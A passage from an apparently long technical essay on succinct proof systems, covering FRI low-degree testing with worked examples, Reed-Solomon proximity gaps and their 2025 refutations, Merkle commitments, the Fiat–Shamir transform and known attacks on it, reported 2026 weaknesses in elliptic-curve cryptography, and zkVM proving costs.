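The errors roughly halve each round as well, so they add up to a constant, which a larger starting field makes smaller.

Their main protocol also reduces the number of rounds from about log S, for a circuit of size S, to log\*(S) plus a constant. log\* is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result is at most 1, and it is no more than 5 for any S up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Rounds slow the prover down even when a hash function replaces the live verifier, because the prover must finish and hash one message before it can start the next, so a GPU can't do these steps in parallel.

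The verifier runs in polylogarithmic time only after preprocessing, and only for circuits with a lot of repeated structure, such as many copies of one smaller circuit. For an arbitrary Boolean circuit, the verifier needs linear time, or private preprocessing that it can use only once. The basic protocol also has a constant soundness error. Known methods for reducing this error to 2⁻λ make the prover larger by a factor of at least a power of log λ.

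### Conversations about claims beyond NP

All these savings are for claims in NP. In 2022, Arnon, Chiesa and Yogev extended the PCP theorem to claims that seem to require interaction, in *A PCP Theorem for Interactive Proofs and Applications*. They showed how to turn any public-coin interactive proof with k rounds into an IOP with k rounds and strings of polynomial length, in which the verifier reads only a constant number of bits of each message, including its own random messages. A PCP for such a claim may have to be exponentially long.

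The prover encodes each message before sending it. At the end, it adds a PCP for the claim that the original verifier would have accepted the whole conversation. The verifier samples this PCP and the encoded messages. Each encoded message must determine the original message without depending on any later string. Otherwise, a prover could wait until it had seen the fourth-round challenge to decide what its third-round message said.

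The verifier still reads more bits in total as k grows. In the 1990s, Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved a result that implies an IOP for PSPACE in which the verifier reads a constant number of bits in total, but that IOP takes polynomially many rounds. The construction by Arnon and colleagues has the same number of rounds as the interactive proof it starts from.

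## How does a verifier test that a long message is a low-degree polynomial?

The Fibonacci protocol left the verifier to check that the values in a long string come from a low-degree polynomial. Any million values at different positions fit some polynomial of degree below a million, so without the prover's help, the verifier would have to read at least a million and one values before it could reject the string.

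With the prover's help, the verifier can perform this test by reading a few thousand symbols. The standard method is FRI, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*. FRI repeatedly halves the polynomial's degree until only a constant is left.

### Folding a polynomial in half

Any polynomial f splits into its even and odd powers, so that f(x) = E(x²) + x·O(x²), where E and O have about half the degree of f. The protocol uses this as follows:

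1. The prover sends a string with the values of f at n positions, which come in pairs x and −x.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge z.
3. The prover sends a new string with the values of E(y) + z·O(y) at the n/2 squares y = x².
4. The two parties repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new string until the polynomial should be a constant, which the prover sends as a single number.
5. The verifier picks random positions in the first string and checks that each string follows from the one before.

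The strings halve in length each time, so together they have fewer than 2n symbols.

Take f(x) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ modulo 17, and let the positions be the eight powers of 2. The prover's first string is

| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 10 | 15 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 16 |

The last four positions are the negatives of the first four. The even part is E(y) = 1 + 3y and the odd part is O(y) = 2 + 4y. If the verifier's challenge is 5, the folded polynomial is 11 + 23y, or 11 + 6y modulo 17. The prover lists the folded polynomial's values at the squares 1, 4, 16 and 13 as 0, 1, 5 and 4. If the next challenge is 2, folding 11 + 6y gives the constant 11 + 2 × 6 = 23, or 6 modulo 17.

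To check a fold, the verifier needs only two symbols, because

E(x²) = (f(x) + f(−x))/2 and O(x²) = (f(x) − f(−x))/(2x).

Suppose the verifier picks x = 2. It reads f(2) = 15 and f(−2) = 11, so E(4) = 26/2 = 13 and O(4) = 4/4 = 1. The folded value at y = 4 should be 13 + 5 × 1 = 18, or 1 modulo 17, and the second string has a 1 there. The verifier then reads that string's value at −4, which is 4, and folds the pair 1 and 4 with the challenge 2. The result is 6, as it should be. I call this sequence of checks, from the first string to the constant, a *chain*.

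 Practitioners usually count each chain as one query, although it reads two symbols from every string.

### Wrong symbols and lucky challenges

Suppose the prover changes f(2) from 15 to 16 and nothing else. The values at 2 and −2 now fold to 7 instead of 1. A chain that starts at either position exposes the mistake, but chains from the other six positions don't, so one chain catches the prover with probability 1/4.

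A prover may also get lucky with a challenge. For example, the degree of f(x) = x⁴ + x⁵ is too high, and no polynomial of degree at most 3 agrees with it at more than five of the eight positions. Its even and odd parts are both y², so the fold is (1 + z)y². If the verifier picks z = 16, which is −1 modulo 17, the fold is zero everywhere, and the prover can be honest from then on and still pass. For every other challenge, the fold is a nonzero multiple of y², which no polynomial of degree at most 1 matches at more than two of the four positions.

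A rate of one lucky challenge in 17 is too high, but one in 2¹²⁸ would be harmless. The soundness proof therefore has to show that only a small fraction of challenges are lucky, whatever string the prover chooses.

### Proximity gaps

The *distance* of a string from the code is the smallest fraction of its symbols that must change to make it a codeword, which is the list of values of a polynomial of degree below k. Like any test that relies on sampling, FRI only rules out strings whose distance is above some threshold γ. This is enough to check the Fibonacci record, because a false step puts the quotient very far from every permitted polynomial.

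Each fold is a combination E + zO of two strings, where z is the challenge. If two different challenges both give folds within γ of the code, subtracting one fold from the other leaves a multiple of O that is within 2γ of the code. E is also within 2γ of the code, with errors at the same positions, so the original string is too. A string farther away than that therefore has at most one lucky challenge. But the guaranteed distance halves in every round. If a string starts at distance 50%, its fold after 20 rounds might be wrong in fewer than one position in a million.

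Earlier practical protocols lost a constant factor in this way each round, so they were limited to about log log n rounds. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that FRI loses almost nothing per round as long as γ is below half the code's minimum distance, so it can fold down to a constant.

The property behind this is the *proximity gap*. A code has a proximity gap up to radius γ if, for any two strings E and O, one of two things holds:

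- only a few values of z bring E + zO within γ of the code, or
- E and O each agree with a codeword on the same set of positions, which makes up at least a fraction 1 − γ of the total.

E and O need to match low-degree polynomials on the same set. When both match at y, f matches a low-degree polynomial at both x and −x. If they matched only at different points, f might not match one anywhere.

The soundness proof works backward from the final constant. Suppose more than a fraction 1 − γ of the possible chains pass. Then the fold of the last string agrees with the constant at every position those chains reach. For all but a few values of the last challenge, the string itself agrees with a codeword at the corresponding positions. This step uses a slightly stronger property, *mutual correlated agreement*, which says that for nearly every z, wherever the combination agrees with a codeword, both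 of its parts do too. Repeating the argument back to the first string shows that it was within γ of the code.

### How many chains the verifier needs

If the first string is farther than γ from the code, and no challenge was lucky, each chain passes with probability at most 1 − γ, and all t chains pass with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵗ. The verifier therefore needs fewer chains if a proximity gap holds for a larger γ.

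Let the *rate* ρ be k/n, the fraction of the string that carries information. Three thresholds matter:

- *Half the minimum distance*, about (1 − ρ)/2. Within this radius of any string there is at most one codeword.
- The *Johnson radius*, 1 − √ρ. Slightly below it, there are never more than a few codewords.
- *Capacity*, 1 − ρ. Beyond it, the number of nearby codewords can be exponential.

At rate 1/2, these thresholds are 25%, about 29.3% and 50%. The table gives the number of chains needed for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, ignoring the small margin that proofs need below each threshold.

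| Rate | Half the minimum distance | Johnson radius | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 309 | 256 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 189 | 128 | 64 |
| 1/16 | 141 | 64 | 32 |

For a polynomial of degree below 2²⁰ at rate 1/2, the verifier reads about 40 symbols per chain, or about 10,000 for 256 chains and 5,000 for 128. In 2020, Eli Ben-Sasson, Dan Carmon, Yuval Ishai, Swastik Kopparty and Shubhangi Saraf proved that Reed-Solomon codes have proximity gaps up to the Johnson radius. They conjectured that the gaps continue up to capacity, and many designers set the number of chains as if this were true.

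### STIR and WHIR

A lower rate needs fewer chains, but it gives the prover a longer first string to compute. STIR, which Gal Arnon, Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Eylon Yogev published in 2024, lowers the rate only for later strings. For example, each round can cut the degree to a quarter and the string's length to a half, which halves the rate. At the Johnson radius, a protocol that starts at rate 1/2 then needs 256 checks in the first round, 128 in the second, 86 in the third, and so on. Ten rounds take about 750 checks, whereas a version of FRI that also cuts the degree to a quarter makes 256 in every round, or 2,560 in total.

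The new positions in STIR are not the squares of the old ones, so the verifier can't compare the strings symbol by symbol. Instead, it computes some folded values from the old string and requires the new polynomial to take those values. It enforces this by division, as the Fibonacci protocol enforced a(5) = 8.

WHIR, by the same four researchers, can also use sum-check to check a claim about the polynomial's values while testing its degree. It mainly reduces the verifier's time, which is typically well under a millisecond. Both protocols depend on proximity gaps, as FRI does.

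### The conjecture fails

In late 2025, three groups independently refuted the strong form of the conjecture. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen were one group. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, also refuted the versions that WHIR and a variant of FRI relied on. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, showed that even a weaker version, in which the number of lucky challenges may grow as any fixed power of n, is false.

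One of the paper's examples has rate 1/16 and uses a field of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For nearly every z, the combination E + zO agrees with some codeword at a quarter of the positions. But no pair of codewords matches E and O simultaneously at more than an eighth of the positions. The combination's distance from the code is therefore 75%, which is exactly the Johnson radius. Just below that radius, the paper proves that the number of lucky challenges is at most proportional to n, improving on an earlier bound proportional to n². At the radius itself, the example has nearly n² lucky challenges.

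Most such examples use fields of characteristic 2, but proximity gaps can also fail over prime fields. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) works out a sketch by Dmitry Krachun and Stepan Kazanin and shows that they can fail there at a distance of order 1/log n below capacity.

Some close relatives of the Reed-Solomon code do have proximity gaps almost up to capacity. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved this for folded Reed-Solomon codes, which bundle several neighbouring values into one symbol, and for Reed-Solomon codes with randomly chosen positions. The second result doesn't directly help FRI, which needs positions that pair up as x and −x in every round.

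### A lost guarantee is not an attack

At rate 1/2, a cheating prover can always send any string it likes, find the polynomial of degree below k that matches the string at half the positions, and fold that polynomial honestly. Each chain then passes with probability 1/2, so 128 chains all pass with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The conjecture was, in effect, that no prover could do much better. Without it, the proof up to the Johnson radius guarantees only 2⁻⁶⁴ for the same 128 chains. The refutation removes the argument for 2⁻¹²⁸, but it doesn't give the prover a strategy that succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴.

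The examples closest to practice help a cheating prover very little. Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe one over a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, at a rate of about 0.492. In it, every combination of the two strings is within 50% of the code, although the pair is slightly farther away. If a cheating prover could use this example in FRI, the prover's chance of passing 128 chains would rise from about 2⁻¹³¹ to 2⁻¹²⁸.

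The same paper does contain an attack in which the prover makes a false toy claim, that some function on a cycle of positions increases by 1 at every step. This is impossible because the changes around a full cycle must add up to zero. Using a string with an enormous number of codewords nearby, the prover can get strings much closer to the code than they should be, with a probability of order 1/n that a larger field doesn't reduce. The attack works only near the radius where such strings exist, which is never below the Johnson radius. It is a good reason not to set parameters too close to that limit.

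A missing proof is still a problem for systems that protect money. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds research on the Ethereum blockchain, has asked teams to reach 128 bits of *provable* security by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*. The foundation also announced the Proximity Prize, nominally a million dollars, for settling how far the gaps extend. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the prize's questions.

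### What the prize has settled

Progress beyond the Johnson radius first required progress on an older problem, *list decoding*, which asks for all the codewords within a given distance of a string. This was because Crites and Stewart had proved that proximity gaps with a small enough error imply short lists of such codewords. For Reed-Solomon codes with prescribed positions, no known general method of list decoding went beyond the Johnson radius, which Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan had reached in 1999.

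The Guruswami–Sudan algorithm looks for a nonzero polynomial Q(X, Y) that vanishes to order m at every point consisting of a position and the string's value there. If a polynomial P agrees with the string at A positions, Q(X, P(X)) has at least mA zeros, counted with multiplicity. If Q(X, P(X)) has degree less than mA, it must be zero everywhere, and P can be found by factoring Q. Such a Q has about m²A²/(2k) coefficients and must satisfy about nm²/2 equations. A nonzero solution must exist if there are more coefficients than equations, which requires A > √(nk), the Johnson radius.

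The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) describes better.codes, a public challenge that the foundation opened in August 2026. Participants use their own AI agents to improve a security bound, and Lean checks every proof. For a code of length 2¹⁸ and rate 1/2, one submission bounded the list size for up to 76,790 errors, slightly beyond the Johnson radius of about 76,780.

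Those ten extra errors led to a general theorem. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the submission's idea with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They let Q depend on the derivatives of P as well. The decoder isn't given these derivatives, but a Taylor expansion ties them to the one value it has, which reduces the number of equations enough to get past √(nk). The candidates for P are then the solutions of a differential equation, and an existing algorithm can list them. Over prime fields, the method works for any choice of positions and up to any fixed margin below capacity.

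*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended the technique to mutual correlated agreement, with an error of at most n^C/q in a field of q elements. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gave simpler proofs of both results, which hold whenever the field's characteristic is greater than k. The counterexamples over prime fields don't contradict these results, because the exponent C depends on the margin, and the margins in those counterexamples shrink as n grows. In characteristic 2, a general bound of this kind is impossible.

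This theorem doesn't let designers go back to 128 chains. For a string of 2²⁰ symbols and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, n^C/q is below 1 only if C is less than 6.4, and Jeronimo does not claim a practical exponent. Quang Dao, Scott Duke Kominers and Justin Thaler have a result that goes only somewhat past the Johnson radius but has an error proportional to n²/q, again in large characteristic. The largest safe radius for a given code and field is still unknown.

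With the usual combination E + zO, the share of lucky challenges is of order n/q even well inside the Johnson radius. For long strings this reduces security by 20 to 30 bits, which pushes designers towards larger fields. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, have the verifier pick two random numbers α and β instead of one, and combine two strings f and g as f(x) + (α + βx)g(x). For strings of 2²⁰ symbols at rate 1/4 over a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, this reduces the error to about 2⁻¹²² at distances close to the Johnson radius, and it works in fields of any characteristic. The classical bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁸, even for distances below half the minimum distance. In exchange, the two strings may agree with codewords at one position fewer than their combination does, which makes almost no difference to the verifier.

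## Who guarantees that the long proof stays fixed while it is being read?

A PCP or IOP verifier relies on the proof string staying the same after the verifier has chosen which symbols to read. If a prover can choose its answers after seeing the queries, soundness is lost. In the test for a three-colouring of a graph, for example, the prover can answer "red" and "blue" for the two ends of whichever edge the verifier picks. The verifier then accepts every time, even if the graph has no valid colouring, and repeating the test doesn't help.

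More elaborate tests fail in the same way, because the verifier decides from a few symbols and the prover only has to find values that the verifier would accept. In FRI, the prover can invent values for f(x) and f(−x), fold them correctly, and invent one new value for each shorter string. It chooses the last invented value so that the final fold gives the right constant. Asking for the symbols one at a time doesn't help, since the prover remembers its earlier answers.

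The verifier could question two isolated provers, or restore the prover to a saved state before each query, but both methods require some control over the prover's machines. When the prover is a stranger on the internet, cryptographers use a hash function to fix the proof.

### Merkle trees

The hash function SHA-256 produces fingerprints of 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find a *collision* for it, that is, two inputs with the same fingerprint. A *Merkle tree*, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, uses such a function to commit to a long string and later reveal single symbols of it:

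1. The prover hashes every symbol of the string.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number. It repeats this until one hash is left, the *root*, and sends the root to the verifier.
3. To *open* a position, the prover sends the symbol and, for each level of the tree, the neighbouring hash on the way to the root.
4. The verifier hashes the symbol, joins the result with each neighbour in turn, and checks that it arrives at the root.

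With eight symbols, a to h, opening c takes three hashes: the hash of d, the hash covering a and b, and the hash covering e to h.

Suppose the prover could open the third position both as c and as some other symbol. The two paths would start from different inputs and end at the same root, so at some step two different inputs would have the same hash. Changing an answer therefore requires finding such a collision. Finding one by trying inputs at random takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second.

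For a string of 2³⁰ symbols, each path contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes. If a symbol takes 16 bytes, one opening is 976 bytes and 300 openings are about 293 kilobytes, while the string itself is 17 gigabytes. Paths merge near the root, so if the prover sends each shared hash only once, the openings for 300 random positions shrink to about 205 kilobytes on average.

An FRI chain needs more hashes, because it opens a position in every string. If each pair x and −x shares a leaf of the tree, a chain that starts in a string of 2³⁰ symbols needs 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 435 hashes. If the chains share no hashes with each other, 256 of them come to 3.8 megabytes. Designers can fold sixteen values into one at each step and store all sixteen in one leaf, which cuts this to 98 hashes per chain and about 1.3 megabytes in total. Halving the number of chains would halve these totals, so designers care a great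 deal whether 128 chains are enough.

### From a conversation to a single message

Joe Kilian applied Merkle trees to PCPs in 1992. The verifier picks a hash function, the prover writes out the PCP and sends the root of its Merkle tree, the verifier sends its coin flips, and the prover opens the positions they select. These four messages can establish any claim in NP, and their length grows only as a power of log n.

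We can show that this is sound by stopping the prover just after it sends the root, then restarting it from that point many times with different coin flips. If it opens each position to the same symbol every time, those symbols form a fixed string, and the soundness of the PCP limits how often the verifier accepts. If it opens some position to two different symbols, the two openings contain a collision. A prover that cheats successfully more often than the PCP allows can therefore be used to find collisions.

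A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and then open positions however it liked, so Kilian's protocol turns a proof into an argument. This weaker guarantee is almost certainly unavoidable for messages this short. Goldreich and Håstad's result on proofs in which the prover sends few bits implies that a *proof* of this length for every problem in NP would give an algorithm for NP that runs in barely more than polynomial time.

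The verifier in Kilian's protocol still has to take part. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested that a prover could replace a verifier's coin flips with a hash of everything sent so far. Silvio Micali applied this *Fiat–Shamir transform* to Kilian's protocol in the 1990s. The prover computes the root, hashes it together with the claim to get the coin flips, opens the positions they select, and publishes the root and the openings. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the openings. A short message of this kind is called a *SNARG*, a succinct non-interactive argument.

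Ben-Sasson and colleagues extended the method to every public-coin IOP when they introduced the model in 2016:

1. The prover hashes the claim to get the first challenge.
2. It computes its first proof string, builds a Merkle tree on it, and hashes the root together with the previous hash to get the next challenge.
3. It repeats step 2 in every round. A last hash determines which positions the verifier would have queried.
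4. The prover publishes the roots and the openings. The verifier recomputes all the hashes, checks the openings, and decides as the IOP verifier would.

The prover and the verifier take about as long as they do in the IOP. The transformation also preserves *zero knowledge*, an optional property that means the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

Programmers must include the whole claim in the first hash. If that hash omits the input in a hashed version of GKR, for example, a cheating prover can make up consistent messages for every layer until the only claim left is about the low-degree extension of the input at a known point. It can then change one value of the input to make that claim true, and the verifier will accept a proof of a false statement about the altered input. Several real systems have had bugs of this type.

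### A prover that can try again

A cheating prover gets one attempt against a live verifier, who sees it fail. If the challenges come from a hash instead, the prover can privately alter its message slightly and hash it again to get a new challenge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for Flock, a fast SNARG from 2026. Flock's designers aim for attacks to take 2¹²⁸ steps, whereas an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ would be enough with a verifier who allows only one attempt. With hashed challenges, a prover that computes a billion hashes a second can make 2⁴⁰ attempts in about 18 minutes.

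Retrying is even more effective against protocols with many weak rounds. Suppose a prover can escape detection in each of 128 rounds with probability 1/2. Against a live verifier, it survives all of them with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. With hashed challenges, it can vary its first message until the challenge is favourable, which takes two attempts on average, then do the same for each later message. The prover finishes after about 256 attempts. If a single hash determined all 128 challenges, the prover would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

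Ben-Sasson and colleagues therefore measured an IOP's resistance to *state restoration attacks*, in which a prover can return the verifier to any earlier point in the conversation, a limited number of times, and receive fresh coin flips. They proved that this resistance almost exactly determines the soundness of the resulting argument. Sum-check over a large field resists these attacks well because the prover's chance of a lucky challenge is tiny in every round.

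### Hash functions are not random

These security proofs use the *random oracle model*, which replaces the hash function with a truly random function that everyone can query. The function returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. The prover can learn a challenge only by querying the function, so a cheating prover can only try many messages in case one produces a challenge it can answer.

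A real hash function, unlike a random oracle, is a short public program. Cryptographers had known for decades that this difference could make a protocol insecure, but *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) notes that the earlier examples were protocols designed to fail. The paper instead attacks a standard succinct argument based on GKR, in which the prover commits to the input of a circuit and then runs GKR with challenges computed by the hash function.

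The core of the attack fits in a small example modulo 101. Suppose a circuit has two outputs, and the prover claims that both are 0. The first challenge is a number r, and the prover has to show that the low-degree extension of the outputs is 0 at r. Now let the circuit calculate r itself and output r and r − 1. The two outputs are never both 0, so the claim is false for every input. But their extension is

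r(1 − x) + (r − 1)x = r − x,

which is 0 at x = r. If r is 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the extension at 5 is 0. The prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly, and the verifier accepts.

No circuit can calculate a live verifier's coin flips in advance, but a circuit can calculate a hashed challenge if it contains the commitment scheme and the hash function. It applies them to its own input and arrives at the same r as the verifier. The hash should also cover the circuit's description, which the circuit can receive as a fingerprint among its inputs.

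Khovratovich and colleagues showed that such a circuit exists for every hash function. They also showed that, for any circuit and any desired output, an attacker can construct a second circuit that computes the same function and comes with an accepted proof of the desired output. Testing the second circuit on every input would reveal nothing wrong with it.

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situation "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" than earlier ones and expects no break of a real system, but he accepts that the result rules out a general proof that the transform is secure. Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), calls idealized models "bogus" and warns that they can lead people to trust totally insecure schemes.

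The attack needs a circuit that contains the proof system's own hash function. Recursive proofs, which Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* covers as background to the attack, already use such circuits. In a recursive proof, the prover shows that it has checked another proof, so the circuit includes a verifier and all the hashing that the verifier does. An ordinary recursive circuit doesn't use the challenge to choose its outputs, but on a blockchain where anyone may submit a program, an attacker can write one that does.

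One repair is to use a hash function that takes more sequential steps than the circuit has layers, so that the circuit can't calculate its own challenge. This conflicts with recursion, for which designers want hash functions that need little computation inside a circuit. Another repair is to have someone other than the prover choose the circuit before anyone picks the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues found attacks for this case too, but they require very deep circuits or further assumptions.

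A third approach is to use hash functions for which the transform is provably sound. Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin did this in 2021 and obtained SNARGs for every polynomial-time computation, assuming only that a well-studied lattice problem is hard. Extending this to all of NP is much harder, because Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that the usual kind of security proof can't derive SNARGs for NP from any standard assumption if the prover may choose the claim after seeing the setup.

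### What different SNARGs assume

A Merkle tree is only one way to commit to a string or a polynomial. Others produce shorter proofs but depend on other problems being hard.

| Commitment | Problem that must be hard | Typical length of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | Finding a collision | Hundreds of kilobytes |
| Elliptic curves with pairings | Discrete logarithms and related problems | A few hundred bytes |
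| Lattices | Finding small solutions to certain linear equations | Tens of kilobytes |

An elliptic curve consists of points that one can add together. Multiplying a point G by a number s is easy, but finding s from G and sG is believed to be hard. This is called the *discrete logarithm problem*. In a scheme that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010, a trusted party picks a secret s, publishes the points G, sG, s²G and so on, and destroys s. The prover commits to a polynomial f by computing the point f(s)G, which it can do without knowing s.

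To show that f(a) = b, the prover sends the point q(s)G, where the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − b)/(X − a) is a polynomial only if the claim is true. The verifier tests whether f(s) − b = q(s)(s − a) using a *pairing*, an operation that can check one multiplication between hidden numbers. This single point replaces the whole Merkle opening. But anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover s, divide f(s) − b by s − a for any false b, and pass the test.

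### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic's AI models refuted in October 2026, was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. None of the SNARGs above relies on it directly. Their security requires particular problems to be hard at particular sizes, and the new algorithm is too slow on its own to solve those problems at those sizes. For example, a formula whose solutions are SHA-256 collisions has tens of thousands of variables. The algorithm's exponent is n times log log n/√(log n), up to a hidden constant. At n = 50,000, that factor is about 1 with base-2 logarithms, so unless the constant is tiny, random search, which takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, is far faster.

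Guan and colleagues do, however, cite a preprint of 28 October 2026 that builds on the refutation to calculate elliptic-curve discrete logarithms in subexponential time. The best earlier method for curves without special weaknesses takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for an n-bit curve. "Subexponential" describes only how the time grows with n, so the result doesn't establish that the 256-bit curves in use can be broken.

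### Elliptic curves in December 2026

More direct evidence of a weakness came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models. The statement names no algorithm. The *New York Times* reported that the weakness concerns elliptic curves, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) adds that one of the newspaper's sources thought it affected only a weaker version of the standard.

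On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation advised people to treat BN254, a curve that many SNARGs use, as insecure even against ordinary computers. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, notes that the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe. Users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, are at greater risk. They withdraw money by presenting a SNARG proving that they made one of the deposits, so anyone who can forge such proofs can take other people's deposits.

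BN254 was already weaker than its designers intended. A pairing translates a discrete logarithm problem on the curve into one in a large finite field, and mathematicians found faster ways to solve it in fields with this structure. Many libraries adopted BN254 for 128-bit security, meaning an attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, but the Internet-Draft *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026) says it provides no more than about 100 bits. Zellic's audit note *BN254 security level* estimates 102 bits and gives this as the reason Zcash moved to a larger curve, BLS12-381.

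That curve is now in doubt too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called it "maybe within nation-state reach", as Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin*. He was relying on unverified rumours, and no one has published an attack, but Ethereum's developers have still reworked their plans towards hash-based cryptography. In any case, a large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography by using Peter Shor's algorithm to calculate discrete logarithms. Recent designs would need fewer than 1,000 error-corrected qubits for a 256-bit curve.

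If a verifier accepted a proof before anyone could break the curve, that proof is still good evidence. Once the attack is possible, a forged proof can look exactly like an honest one, so a verifier has to know when the prover produced it.

### Hash functions and lattices

The joint statement says that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. This is reassuring for SNARGs that use Merkle trees, although finding a collision is easier than forging such a signature. The open problems of hash-based SNARGs concern proximity gaps and the step from random functions to real hash functions.

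Lattice-based SNARGs need a separate assessment. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the weaknesses in deployed systems. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on *structured* lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is not much slower than polynomial time. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the quantum algorithm doesn't break NIST's lattice standards but expects it to improve.

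Most practical lattice SNARGs also use structured lattices, because the structure makes them faster and their proofs shorter. Their parameters differ from those of the standards, so the panel's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them. Their designers have to check each scheme against the new algorithm. Unstructured lattices avoid this attack, but they make messages longer and provers slower.

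## What does proving cost in practice, and can it cover a neural network?

The protocols described so far check circuits, formulas and short rules like the Fibonacci one. Few programmers want to write software in that form, so most general-purpose systems now use a *zkVM*, a simulated processor for which a prover can show that every step followed the rules. Programmers write ordinary code, usually in Rust, and compile it for the zkVM's instruction set, usually RISC-V, a simple open standard. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, though many users want only a short proof, not secrecy.

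### Proving an ordinary program

*Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains that a zkVM records a run in a table with one row per clock cycle and columns for the processor's registers. The prover shows that each row follows from the one before, as in the Fibonacci record. Extra tables cover the memory and common operations such as hashing, and the prover must also show that all the tables agree. The work of proving therefore grows with the number of cycles. For a long run, the prover usually cuts the table into segments, proves each one, and merges the proofs by recursion.

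In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much slower proving is than running the program. They ran nanoda, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, inside a zkVM called SP1. The table shows their results for the theorem that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers. The last column is for a version that compresses SP1's proof and hides the Lean proof.

| | Ordinary Lean check | SP1 proof | Compressed proof |
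|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | – | 120 s | 957 s |
| Size | 61 KB | 5.62 MB | 4.05 KB |
| Time to check | 2.6 ms | 135 ms | 276 ms |

Producing the SP1 proof took about 46,000 times as long as checking the theorem directly. For an even simpler theorem, the factor was about 10,000. Checking either proof also took far longer than the direct check, so the only real benefit for a computation this small is secrecy.

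Verification can be slow in other cases too. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes running a C compiler inside a zkVM so that users can check that a program came from the stated source code. Verification took 48 seconds for a 140-byte file and 69 seconds for an 83-kilobyte file, whose proof was 114 megabytes. An ordinary compiler handles such files in well under a second. By contrast, *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports verification times between 0.04 and 0.73 seconds for the zkVM RISC Zero.

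The overhead also depends on what the program does. In the portfolio-search program measured in *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026), hashing took 40% of the time on a normal processor but only 0.4% of the cycles in the zkVM. Evaluating the portfolios took 17% of the processor time and 74% of the zkVM cycles. This is probably because zkVMs have special tables for hashing but have to build up arithmetic with fractions from many simple instructions. On a blockchain, an attacker can exploit such differences by submitting transactions that take little computation to run but a great deal to prove, which *Unaligned Incentives* calls a "prover killer" attack.

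### One prover and thousands of verifiers

If proving takes 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, a proof reduces total computation only if it replaces more than 10,000 runs. Ethereum is one of the few places where this can happen, because thousands of computers re-execute every block of transactions. *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* sets out steps towards letting them check a proof instead.

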